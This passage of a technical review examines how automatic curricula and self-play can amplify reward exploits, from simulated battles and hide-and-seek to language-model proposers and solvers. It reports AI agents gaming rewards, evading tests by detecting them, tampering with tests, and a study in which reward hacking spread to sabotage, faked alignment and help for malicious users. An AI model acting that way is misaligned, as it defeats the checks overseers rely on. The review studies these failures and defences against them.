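Dharna and colleagues collected two cases from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small simulated battles, that illustrate both possibilities, though neither involved a regret teacher. In one, the agents earned reward for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some enemy shields regenerate, so the agents let them recover and then damaged them again instead of destroying the units. In the other, the researchers had removed the rewards for intermediate progress. The agents learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units, and the game's built-in AI, which was fairly competent, took over and fought for them.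 Rewarding only the outcome did not prevent this, because leaving the area was easier than learning to fight. The researchers fixed it by changing how the simulator handled the boundary.

### Which steps researchers have observed

The argument that regret amplifies exploits is theoretical, but researchers have observed several of its steps separately. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that regret teachers can greatly increase the share of rare, high-regret levels. In Keys and Chests, a teacher that relied on past returns underrated the distinguishing levels, where students were unlikely to get a high return by chance. Such a teacher would also overlook a bug that the student had never found. Agents trained without regret teachers have exploited many kinds of faulty reward. An exploit seems to have arisen within regret training in the PAIRED robotics trial described earlier, but there the teacher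 exploited its own score by treating the two students differently.

A direct test would plant a known bug in a small share of levels and compare how often students learn to use it under regret and under randomization. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran a related test without a regret teacher. They trained small language models on programming problems with known loopholes in the grading, in 325 runs, and recorded when at least half of a model's answers exploited a loophole. Models reached this point sooner when easier problems came first than under many other orders. The researchers suggest that this is because the hard problems then come late in training, when correct answers are rare and compete less with the exploit. Four orders that they chose with the help of a training simulation delayed this point by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders of the same problems.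 Sampling more answers per problem made models reach it sooner, as one would expect if a rare exploit has to turn up by chance before training can reinforce it.

### Exploits in hide-and-seek and simulated evolution

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite reward. Each level had randomly placed rooms and walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. The hiders had time to prepare before the seekers could move. The teams trained by *self-play*, in which agents compete against copies of themselves, so each team's progress gave the other a new problem.

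After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers later learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders responded by moving the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them in place. The team expected the progression to end there, but after 380 million episodes the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. They could do this because the simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before building their shelter.

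Climbing onto a box in this way became useful only after the hiders had locked up the ramps, so competition created the situations in which the exploit was rewarded. Competition also led to a defence, but agents can learn such a defence only if the exploit reduces another learning agent's reward. In the parcel task, no other agent loses reward when the robot scores the same delivery five times.

Dharna and colleagues describe two further exploits from the project. An early version of the game had no outer boundary, and the hiders learned to run away indefinitely, carrying a wall with them. The researchers enclosed the area and added a penalty for leaving it. In the enclosed version, the hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it out through the wall, where the seekers could not use it.

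Similar behaviour appears in evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy, alter and select simulated creatures or pieces of code. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects examples. In one from 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve creatures that could move across the ground, and scored them by their average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and gained speed by falling over. Sims prevented this by letting each body settle before measuring its speed.

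In another project, Krcah bred creatures to jump and at first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some creatures became tall towers that did not move. Krcah then measured how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground. This stopped the towers from scoring well, but some creatures improved their scores almost tenfold by evolving a heavy head on a long pole. As they toppled over, the foot of the pole swung high into the air.

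None of these systems used a regret teacher. They show that training can find faults that researchers did not anticipate, which is a condition for amplification, but they don't show how much a regret teacher would add.

### Whether varied levels remove exploits

Defenders of automatic curricula can reply that varied training makes exploits less useful. An exploit that depends on an exact wall position or amount of friction will fail on most other levels. The review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) describes domain randomization as a way to stop a robot from overfitting to the quirks of one simulation.

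Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, provide a clear example. They trained an agent inside a neural network that had learned to imitate a game based on Doom. The agent had to avoid fireballs, and its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100. In early experiments, it found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made their fireballs disappear, neither of which was possible in the real game. The researchers then changed the simulator's *temperature*, a setting that controls how random its predictions are:

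| Temperature in training | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random scored 210 in the real game, so training at the two lowest temperatures was useless. Compared with agents trained at those temperatures, the agent trained at 1.15 scored less than half as much in the simulator but more than five times as much in the real game. The result at the lowest temperature exaggerates the role of exploits, because the simulated monsters did not fire regardless of what the agent did. Scores at 1.15 also varied widely between attempts, but training with more randomness clearly worked better up to a point.

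Varying the levels can discourage an exploit only if the exploit fails on some of them. In hide-and-seek, the rooms, walls and boxes varied from level to level, but the rule that made box riding possible was always the same. When Baker and colleagues reduced the randomization, fewer of the six stages of strategy appeared, so variety may even have helped the agents reach the exploit.

Lehman and colleagues describe one exploit that randomization removed and another that it only weakened. In the first, simulated agents were supposed to learn which objects were safe to eat, but food and poison always alternated. Networks evolved that ignored the objects and reversed their previous choice. Randomizing the order of the objects solved the problem. In the second, the researcher Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to replicate faster. The system tested each mutant separately and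 eliminated any that replicated faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that stopped replicating whenever they received the test's fixed inputs. After Ofria randomized those inputs, organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that speed up replication. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria eventually had to track replication rates along each lineage in the normal environment.

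The way the teacher chooses levels also matters. Suppose that the parcel robot cannot tell which version of the physics it is in. Pushing the parcel into the wall earns 5 in the faulty version and 0 in all the others, while honest delivery always earns 1. If 5% of training levels use the faulty version, the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Regret with the fault | Regret without it | Average return in training | Return if the real world has no such fault |
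|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Always tries the exploit | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Tries the exploit 80% of the time | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.2 |

In this example, randomization favours honest delivery as long as the fault affects fewer than 20% of levels. However rare the fault is, minimax regret selects the third policy, which uses the exploit, because that policy has the smallest maximum regret.

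If the robot can tell the versions apart, it can use the bug where it works and deliver honestly elsewhere. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) notes that policies with memory can potentially identify the properties of the current environment and adapt to them. This usually helps, since a robot should walk differently on ice and on carpet, but it also means that training on varied versions may not remove an exploit. A robot with memory could briefly test the wall and cheat only if the bug is present. In a real warehouse without the bug, it would behave honestly, though it might still waste time on the test.

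Adaptive selection does not always undo the benefits of variety. In *Active Domain Randomization*, Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) trained robots more often in simulator settings where their behaviour differed most from their behaviour in a reference simulation. On simulated and real robots, this produced more robust and consistent policies than uniform sampling. A teacher can look for difficult physics without obvious harm, but the teacher in this study selected settings by differences in behaviour, not by regret.

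### When another player is part of the level

In a game with several players, the best score a student can get depends on how the others play, so its regret does too. Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. A student that plays each move a third of the time averages 0 against any opponent. If the opponent always plays rock, the student could score 1 by playing paper, so its regret is 1.

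If the student can recognise this opponent, perhaps from its earlier moves, a regret teacher will keep pairing the two until the student plays paper. If the student cannot recognise its opponents, uniform play is already the minimax regret policy. Any policy's average returns against the three opponents who always play rock, always paper and always scissors add up to zero, so the policy earns 0 or less against at least one of them. The best response to that opponent would earn 1, so the policy's largest regret is at least 1. Uniform play has a regret of exactly 1 against each of the three.

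Exploiting an opponent differs from exploiting a bug, because taking advantage of a predictable player is usually part of the game. But it can be risky, since an opponent could play rock for ten rounds to draw the student into playing paper and then switch to scissors. Whether regret training discourages the student from falling for this depends on whether the training population includes such opponents.

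A regret teacher can also favour weak opponents over strong ones. Against an opponent who plays uniformly, every policy earns 0 on average and has no regret. If the teacher can choose between this opponent and the one who always plays rock, it will choose the rock player, because the student is missing an easy win there.

### MAESTRO's joint choice of levels and opponents

Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, extended prioritized level replay to games between two competing agents. They argued that a teacher should choose the level and the opponent together, because a maze of corridors may be difficult against one opponent and easy against another. Their example gives the student's regret against three opponents on four levels:

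| Opponent | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |

Level 3 has the highest average regret among the levels, and opponent C has the highest among the opponents. A teacher that chose the two separately would pair C with level 3, where the regret is 0.4. A joint search would pair opponent A with level 1, where the regret is 0.6.

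MAESTRO's opponents are earlier copies of the student, saved at intervals during training. Because these copies are fixed, changes in the opponent cannot make the regret estimates out of date. Each opponent has its own buffer of high-regret levels. The algorithm usually picks the opponent whose buffer contains the level with the highest regret, but it gives every other opponent a minimum chance of selection. It then replays a level from the chosen opponent's buffer or scores a new random one, as in robust replay.

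Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO on LaserTag, a grid game in which two agents try to tag each other with a laser, and on a two-car version of the racing game. They compared it with six combinations of older methods, each of which used randomization or robust replay to choose levels and one of three forms of self-play to choose opponents. Agents from all the methods played one another on 13 unfamiliar LaserTag levels and 21 Formula One tracks. MAESTRO's agents had the highest average returns in both games. On four LaserTag levels and three racing tracks, they also beat specialists that had trained only on that level or track for the same number of updates.

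As training progressed, MAESTRO chose LaserTag levels with more walls. It first favoured larger grids, then smaller ones as stronger opponents entered the population, since players meet sooner on a small grid. The student's regret estimates at the end of training also supported choosing levels and opponents jointly, because the level with the highest average regret and the opponent with the highest average regret did not form the pair with the highest regret.

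Samvelyan and colleagues proved that, in a two-player zero-sum game where both players can see the whole level, the student's equilibrium strategy is a Nash equilibrium on every level the teacher uses. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to choose each move at random with equal probability, which gives up the chance to exploit weak players but cannot be beaten on average. The proof assumes the opponents have adapted to play as well as possible against the student. In practice, they are frozen earlier copies of the student that were not trained to beat the current one. The tournaments also matched MAESTRO's agents with agents trained by other methods, not with opponents built specifically to defeat them.

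### Strong Go programs with serious weaknesses

KataGo, a program trained largely by self-play, can play the board game Go at a superhuman level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained attacking programs against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attackers lost to human amateurs, but they consistently beat KataGo by steering games into unusual positions that it misjudged.

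Self-play may not correct such a weakness because both players share it. If neither copy can play a type of position well, neither learns to create it, and the weakness rarely loses a game. PAIRED had the same problem in the key mazes, where neither student had learned to use keys. A population of past copies, like MAESTRO's, is more varied than a single opponent but may still share the weakness.

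An attacker that keeps winning would reveal high regret, since better play would beat it, but such attackers are hard to find. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested several defences for Go programs, including training on the positions used in known attacks and repeated rounds of training against new attackers. The defences helped against the attacks they were designed for, but newly trained attackers could still defeat the programs. Low regret against every opponent in training is therefore weak evidence of low regret against one trained later.

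Regret can also guide the search for weaknesses after training. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MADRID, which starts from game situations, alters them at random, and keeps those with the highest regret, measured by comparing the trained agent with a reference agent. In a football video game, it stored situations separately for each of 160 areas where the ball could be, to keep the results varied. It found situations in which TiZero, a strong existing agent, performed badly, including some that led to offsides. Because the search leaves the tested agent unchanged, researchers can check whether each high-regret situation reveals a real weakness or a fault in the game before training on it.

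### Curricula for human partners

When players share a reward, the student benefits from adapting to its partner's habits, even inefficient ones. Self-play prepares an agent poorly for this because its training partner always behaves much like the agent itself. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha et al., 2025) studies this problem. "Zero-shot" means that the agents trained without human data and had never played with the people who tested them.

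They used Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen and cook and serve as many soups as possible. Their method follows MAESTRO's design but picks the partner and kitchen layout pairs where the student's return is lowest, instead of those with the highest estimated regret. They trained on 6,000 generated layouts and tested on five new ones, first with a program that imitates human players and then with 20 people.

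The agents outperformed those from MAESTRO, robust replay and domain randomization on all five layouts when playing with the imitation program, and on all but the hardest layout when playing with people. Participants also rated them as more collaborative and preferred them overall. When agents from the different methods played together, robust replay and MAESTRO did worse than domain randomization. Using return instead of estimated regret as the score also improved robust replay.

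You et al. conclude that regret is unsuitable for cooperation because it does not measure how well the players coordinate. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because MAESTRO and robust replay estimated regret by positive value loss, which Rutherford et al. had found unreliable in other environments. The estimate may have been poor in Overcooked too, since MAESTRO's choices drifted towards easier layouts during training. You et al. did not test a more accurate estimate.

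Choosing by low return is the worst-case rule, which failed badly in the hopper and cheese experiments because it favoured impossible levels. You et al. used a path-finding algorithm to exclude layouts where players could not reach the equipment, which probably removed much of that problem. But a partner can still make a high return impossible. Suppose one partner mostly stands still, so the best possible return is 20, and the student already earns 20. With a more active partner, the best possible return is 100 and the student earns 60. The low-return rule selects the first partner, although the student has nothing left to gain, whereas a rule based on true regret would select the second. You et al. acknowledge that their rule can choose pairs that are too hard to learn from, and suggest looking for a score that favours learnable ones.

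They also trained the student with earlier copies of itself, which they say fail to teach it diverse strategies. A person may wait for the student to move first, or insist on doing a job the student has always done itself. If none of the copies ever behaved that way, the teacher could not choose such a partner, whether it selected for low return or high regret.

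## Generated tasks and self-play for language models

Developers often train language models further by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems. An automatic curriculum for this training has the same parts as one for mazes. A level is a task, such as a maths problem, and the student is a *solver* that writes an answer. A *checker* compares the answer with a reference and gives a reward, usually 1 or 0. The teacher either selects existing tasks or is a *proposer*, a language model that writes new ones.

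A proposer can create faulty rewards as well as unusual situations. Each new maths problem, for example, needs its own reference answer, and if that answer is wrong, the reward is wrong too. In a maze, by contrast, the rule that rewards reaching the goal stays correct wherever the teacher puts the walls.

### Selecting existing problems

*LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) applied learnability to collections of problems with known answers. Many training algorithms for language models sample several answers to a problem and make the better-than-average ones more probable. If every answer succeeds or every answer fails, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

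At each training step, LILO draws four times as many problems as it needs and samples eight answers to each. It scores each problem by p(1−p), where p is the fraction of correct answers, and trains on the highest-scoring quarter. Unlike Sampling for Learnability, LILO adds no random problems to its batches. It also reselects problems at every step, because language models overfitted badly to an infrequently updated buffer.

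Foster and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the improvement from one small training step cannot exceed a quantity that grows with p(1−p). High learnability therefore allows a large improvement but does not ensure one.

The experiments used small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and three training algorithms. The datasets included MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (school problems) and ORZ57K (a mixture of 57,000 problems).

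| Algorithm | Training problems | Test accuracy, ordinary selection | Test accuracy, LILO | Reduction in steps to match ordinary selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5-fold |
| PPO | GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9-fold |
| VinePPO | MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2-fold |
| VinePPO | GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3-fold |
| GRPO | ORZ57K | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5-fold |

The last column leaves out the time spent on scoring. A PPO step took 280 seconds with LILO and 220 without it, so using 2.5 times fewer steps cut training time by about half. VinePPO already samples many answers per problem, and LILO made its steps only 2.5% longer.

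LILO sped up learning but did not make the skill more general. On GSM8K, training accuracy approached 95% while test accuracy stayed below 60%, and LILO did not change the ratio between the two. In a model already heavily trained with reinforcement learning, LILO still found problems with high learnability, but training on them hardly helped.

A teacher that only selects problems cannot create a faulty one, but it can favour faulty ones already in the collection. Suppose that late in training the solver has mastered 960 of 1,000 problems. Another 20 are sound but hard, and the last 20 have wrong reference answers, which the solver sometimes matches. The faulty problems would make up 2% of training under uniform selection, and could make up half under a learnability teacher such as LILO. The solver would therefore learn the wrong answers sooner with LILO. But the mastered problems do not change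 the solver, so even under uniform selection half of the problems that do change it are faulty. LILO would increase the wrong answers' share of what the solver learns only if the solver's success rates on the faulty problems were closer to one half than its success rates on the hard, sound ones.

### Absolute Zero and tasks checked by a program

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a language model without any collection of problems. One model acts as both proposer and solver, and each task is built from a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. Training repeats the following cycle:

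1. The proposer sees a few earlier tasks and writes a new program and input, with instructions to make them different.
2. Python runs the program. The system rejects it if it crashes, uses certain risky packages or gives different outputs in two runs. Otherwise, its output becomes part of the task.
3. The solver sees part of the task and works out the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples.
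4. Python checks the solver's answers, and the model learns from its rewards in both roles.

The proposer's reward depends on the solver's average success rate on the task, r̄:

reward = 0 if r̄ is 0 or 1, and 1 − r̄ otherwise.

Zhao and colleagues call this a learnability reward, but it favours much harder tasks than p(1−p) does. The proposer receives 0.9 when the solver succeeds in one attempt out of ten and 0.5 when it succeeds in five, whereas p(1−p) would give 0.09 and 0.25. The formula is closer to regret, with a single success serving as evidence that the task is solvable.

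The main experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter programming model. Its average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on programming tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests, although it had trained only on programming tasks it had generated. Its overall average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of that size, which had trained on problems people had collected.

The proposer's reward accounted for little of this improvement. On a general 7-billion-parameter model, the full method scored 46.8, compared with 45.4 when only the solver was trained and the model still wrote the tasks. When the team stopped showing the proposer earlier tasks, the score fell to 43.8, so task variety seems to have mattered more than rewarding the proposer for difficulty.

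The team also found that some tasks were easier than they looked. In one variant, meant to make tasks steadily harder, the proposer had to write a program f that built on an earlier program g. It often wrote an f that just returned the result of g. The team dropped the variant, but suggested running both programs and penalising the proposer when their results matched.

Some programs contained variables that gave away the answer. Removing these variables lowered performance on the self-play tasks, and the team left them in, arguing that the solver might still learn from reasoning towards an answer it could see. Removing comments from the programs also lowered performance, perhaps because the comments served as hints that made otherwise impossible tasks solvable. Under the reward formula, the proposer gets nothing for a leak that makes a task trivial, but it can get almost the full reward for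 a hint that lets the solver occasionally succeed on an otherwise impossible task.

One model the team trained this way, based on Llama 3.1, produced some alarming reasoning, including a statement that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The team called for more work on safety. They did not test whether self-play caused such reasoning, and a few examples cannot show that it did.

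### R-Zero and answers chosen by majority vote

A program can check a prediction about code, but it cannot check the answer to every maths problem written in words. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, let the solver supply the reference answers itself. The solver answers each new question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If p̂ is the share of answers that match the label, the proposer earns

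max(0, 1 − 2|p̂ − ½| − repetition penalty).

Without the penalty, the reward is highest when half of the answers agree. The penalty equals the share of the batch made up of similarly worded questions, so each question in a group that fills a quarter of the batch loses 0.25 from its reward.

The proposer and solver start as copies of the same model but train separately. After the proposer has trained for a while, it writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree. The solver then trains on the kept questions and earns a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the label. The process repeats with the updated solver.

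With a 4-billion-parameter model, the average mathematics score rose from 42.6 to 49.1 after three rounds and then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. The labels got worse throughout. The table shows the scores and the share of correct labels, as judged by the language model Gemini, for the standard version and for one in which a single model played both roles:

| Round | Score, separate models | Correct labels, separate models | Score, single model | Correct labels, single model |
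|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

Huang and colleagues suspect that a model answering its own questions becomes overconfident. The share of correct labels fell from 79% to 63% over the first three rounds, in a separate sample of 200 questions per round with GPT-4o as the judge.

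Wrong labels do not fully explain the eventual decline. The 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when about half of its labels were wrong, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked in the first round, when only 29% of its labels were wrong. The team suggests that training on self-generated data may also reduce the variety of a model's answers or amplify its biases.

They conclude that the proposer learned to write harder questions, because the first-round solver scored 59% on first-round questions and 47% on third-round questions. Ambiguous questions would also lower the score, so these figures alone do not show how much of the drop came from greater difficulty.

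### How flawed tasks can reward the proposer

The question "How many months have 28 days?" can be read in two ways, one giving the answer 1 and the other 12. If the solver gives each answer five times, p̂ is 0.5 and the proposer receives the maximum reward of 1, before any repetition penalty. The proposer receives only 0.4 for a clear problem that the solver gets right eight times out of ten, and R-Zero's filter discards that problem. The ambiguous question passes the filter, and the solver learns to prefer whichever reading became the label.

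Once the solver settles on one reading of an ambiguous question, that question stops producing reward and the proposer has to generate another. The repetition penalty discourages batches of rewordings of the same trick, but not batches of different ambiguous questions.

Majority voting can also strengthen mistakes, because the solver's most common answer counts as correct. If six of ten answers agree on a wrong number and the other four are right, the system keeps the question and rewards the wrong number. If all ten agree on the wrong number, the proposer earns nothing and the filter drops the question, so training never corrects the error. PAIRED has a similar difficulty with the key mazes, since neither system can reveal a weakness that all its players share.

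The filter still raised the average score, from 47.4 to 49.1 in mathematics and from 26.7 to 31.2 on general reasoning tests. Removing the repetition penalty lowered the mathematics score to 45.8. Very low agreement often indicates a badly posed question, so the filter probably removed many of these. However, it cannot detect a question with two equally popular readings.

Checking answers by running a program is stricter but does not eliminate the problem. Suppose a proposer in Absolute Zero writes a program that puts a number through a thousand arithmetic steps and returns the last digit. The program passes the checks because it gives the same output every time. If the solver cannot follow the steps and guesses, it is right about 10% of the time. Over ten attempts, the proposer's expected reward is about 0.55, after accounting for the 35% chance that every guess fails and the proposer earns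 nothing. A task on which the solver succeeds 70% of the time and could still improve earns the proposer only about 0.3. As with the T-shaped corridors described earlier, the proposer can earn reward from a task on which practice may never help.

Foster and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in LILO and give the example of asking a model how a coin has just landed. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) raises a related objection to using R-Zero's reward for agents that work with images and tools. The reward measures how unsure the solver is, not whether the problem calls for a tool or would teach the solver to use one better.

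When the checker is another language model, the solver earns reward for any answer the checker accepts, true or not, as with the engineer's marks in Friedl and colleagues' example. A proposer rewarded for intermediate solver success rates could gain reward by choosing topics that the checker judges erratically. Zhao and colleagues chose a program as their checker partly because models can learn to exploit a learned checker.

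### Language models that write environments

A language model can also write whole environments to train a different kind of learner. OMNI-EPIC, which Faldor and colleagues published in 2025, used language models to program varied environments, looking for ones that were both interesting and learnable. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* describes OMNI-EPIC as a search for separate behaviours. Its own aim was to build a sequence of environments that would help an agent progress in one difficult game.

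DiCode is a teacher that generates levels for Craftax, a game in which an agent must gather materials, make equipment and fight its way down through underground floors. The agent is trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and is not a language model, but DiCode uses a language model with 235 billion parameters. Each cycle starts from an existing level. To be eligible, a level must be one that the agent solves at least half the time, and the agent must solve each level already generated from it, if there are any, less than a quarter of the time. DiCode favours the eligible levels with the highest learnability. The language model reads a description of the chosen level and the agent's success rates, describes a new level, and writes the code for it. A short test run removes programs that do not work.

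The code can change the map, the starting equipment, the strength of monsters and the goal. In one case, the agent had become good at a level that supplied workbenches and materials for making iron armour. The language model then wrote a version without these aids and with a harder goal. A fifth of training still happens in the normal game, to keep the agent from adapting only to the generated levels.

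The first reward design caused an exploit-like problem in which agents collected Craftax's frequent small rewards for simple things, such as eating and collecting materials, instead of pursuing a level's goal. The language model then received a low success rate that could mean either that the level was too hard or that the agent was ignoring its goal. The researchers added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's recent average return in the normal game, and ended the episode once the agent reached it. They also withheld the usual reward for any achievement that the level's starting conditions already satisfied.

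After 2 billion steps, DiCode's agents had an average return of 48.6 in unseen worlds, compared with 41.6 for the best alternative. They also prepared more thoroughly, making iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15%, and they reached the second underground floor in 32%, compared with 9%. They defeated gnome warriors in 15% of episodes, while agents from the other methods never did.

Further tests isolated the parts of the method:

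| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full DiCode | 48.6 |
| Parent levels chosen at random | 46.4 |
| Language model with 80 billion parameters | 45.9 |
| Language model with 30 billion parameters | 44.4 |
| Language model chooses only the goal | 42.8 |
| No information about the agent or parent level | 41.1 |

Training on levels generated without information about the agent or the parent level worked no better than ordinary training in the game. This is good evidence that the improvement came from adapting levels to the agent, and not from the extra variety alone. Choosing parent levels at random had a modest effect on the average but cut the success rate against gnome warriors to 0.6%.

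DiCode's score, like LILO's, can stay high on levels decided by luck. The paper suggests also measuring whether the success rate is rising, since it would not rise on such levels.

### Which environments to combine

Developers can use language models and other generators to build large collections of environments, but training on all of them may not help. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) assembled 200 environments for agents that take in both images and text. They found that adding more kinds of environment sometimes lowered performance when total computation was fixed.

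The images seem to have been part of the problem. The team made two versions of the same environments that differed only in whether the agent saw pictures or text descriptions. With text, models each trained on a single environment averaged 70.4, and one model trained on all of them averaged 69.5. With pictures, the average fell from 48.4 to 43.2. Updates from different environments also conflicted more often with pictures, meaning that a change that helped in one environment tended to hurt in another.

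Zhu and colleagues therefore chose a smaller set. They used GPT-5 to divide recorded attempts into abilities, such as identifying the position of a target, and found 72 core abilities. Their algorithm adds one environment at a time, choosing the one with the highest value of

λ₁ × new abilities covered − λ₂ × similarity to chosen environments − λ₃ × conflict with chosen environments,

where the three λs are adjustable weights. It stopped after 30 environments, when these covered all the core abilities. Training on this subset gave better results than training on all 200.

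The conflict term could have a drawback that the team did not examine. If most environments reward a proxy goal, an environment that penalises it will produce updates in the opposite direction. In the mouse example, mazes with the cheese away from the corner would conflict with the rest in this way. The algorithm could then leave out the environments needed to correct the goal, unless they also covered an ability that no other environment did.

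The second part of the method adapts to the agent. At first, the agent gets text descriptions of what the picture shows and how the environment works. In one test, a text summary of the state raised the average score on single-turn tasks from 13.5 to 31.7. As the agent improves, training gradually removes these descriptions and, within each stage, moves to larger problems. The agent still practises some earlier stages so that it does not forget them. Together, the two parts produced an average relative gain of 143%, though the agents started from low scores.

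An agent that always has the text during training could learn to ignore the picture, because the text often contains what it needs. Removing the text creates levels where ignoring the picture lowers the agent's reward.

### Reward hacking and its wider effects

Language model researchers usually call the use of exploits *reward hacking*. In programming tasks, a model may alter the tests or write code that detects them, instead of solving the problem. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, built two defences into DiscoGen, a generator of billions of research tasks for AI agents. In a typical task, the agent must invent part of a learning algorithm, such as the formula that measures a network's errors.

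Before the final test, DiscoGen restores every file the agent was not supposed to change, which undoes any tampering with the scoring. It creates the test materials only after the agent has finished, and uses datasets the agent has not seen. Algorithms often did worse on these datasets than on the ones the agent had worked with, so scores from the original datasets alone would have overstated their performance. Goldie and colleagues suggest using the generator for automatic curricula, but they drew tasks at random in their own experiment.

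If such defences fail, the damage may extend beyond the task. In a November 2025 study of reward hacking, Anthropic researchers taught a pretrained model about hacking strategies, through specially written documents or through its instructions. They then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that were vulnerable to these hacks. The model learned to hack them and also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage code, including code for the study itself.

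After ordinary safety training with chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent. Three measures were effective: preventing the hacking, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in that setting. With the last method, called *inoculation prompting*, the model still learned to hack, but this no longer led to other kinds of misbehaviour.

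The study shows how serious the consequences of a learned exploit can be. It did not test an adaptive curriculum, so it does not show whether a teacher that adapts to the solver makes exploits more common. Foster and colleagues compared adaptive with ordinary selection, but they measured accuracy and speed, not hacking. The SimHack experiments described earlier are closer to a test of this. They showed that the order of problems affects how soon hacking takes over, but those orders did not depend on the model's performance.

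Inoculation prompting may be harder to combine with a proposer that keeps writing new tasks. Developers can describe the kind of hack they expect, but the proposer may create a loophole nobody has noticed, and an instruction that covers only known hacks might not apply to it.
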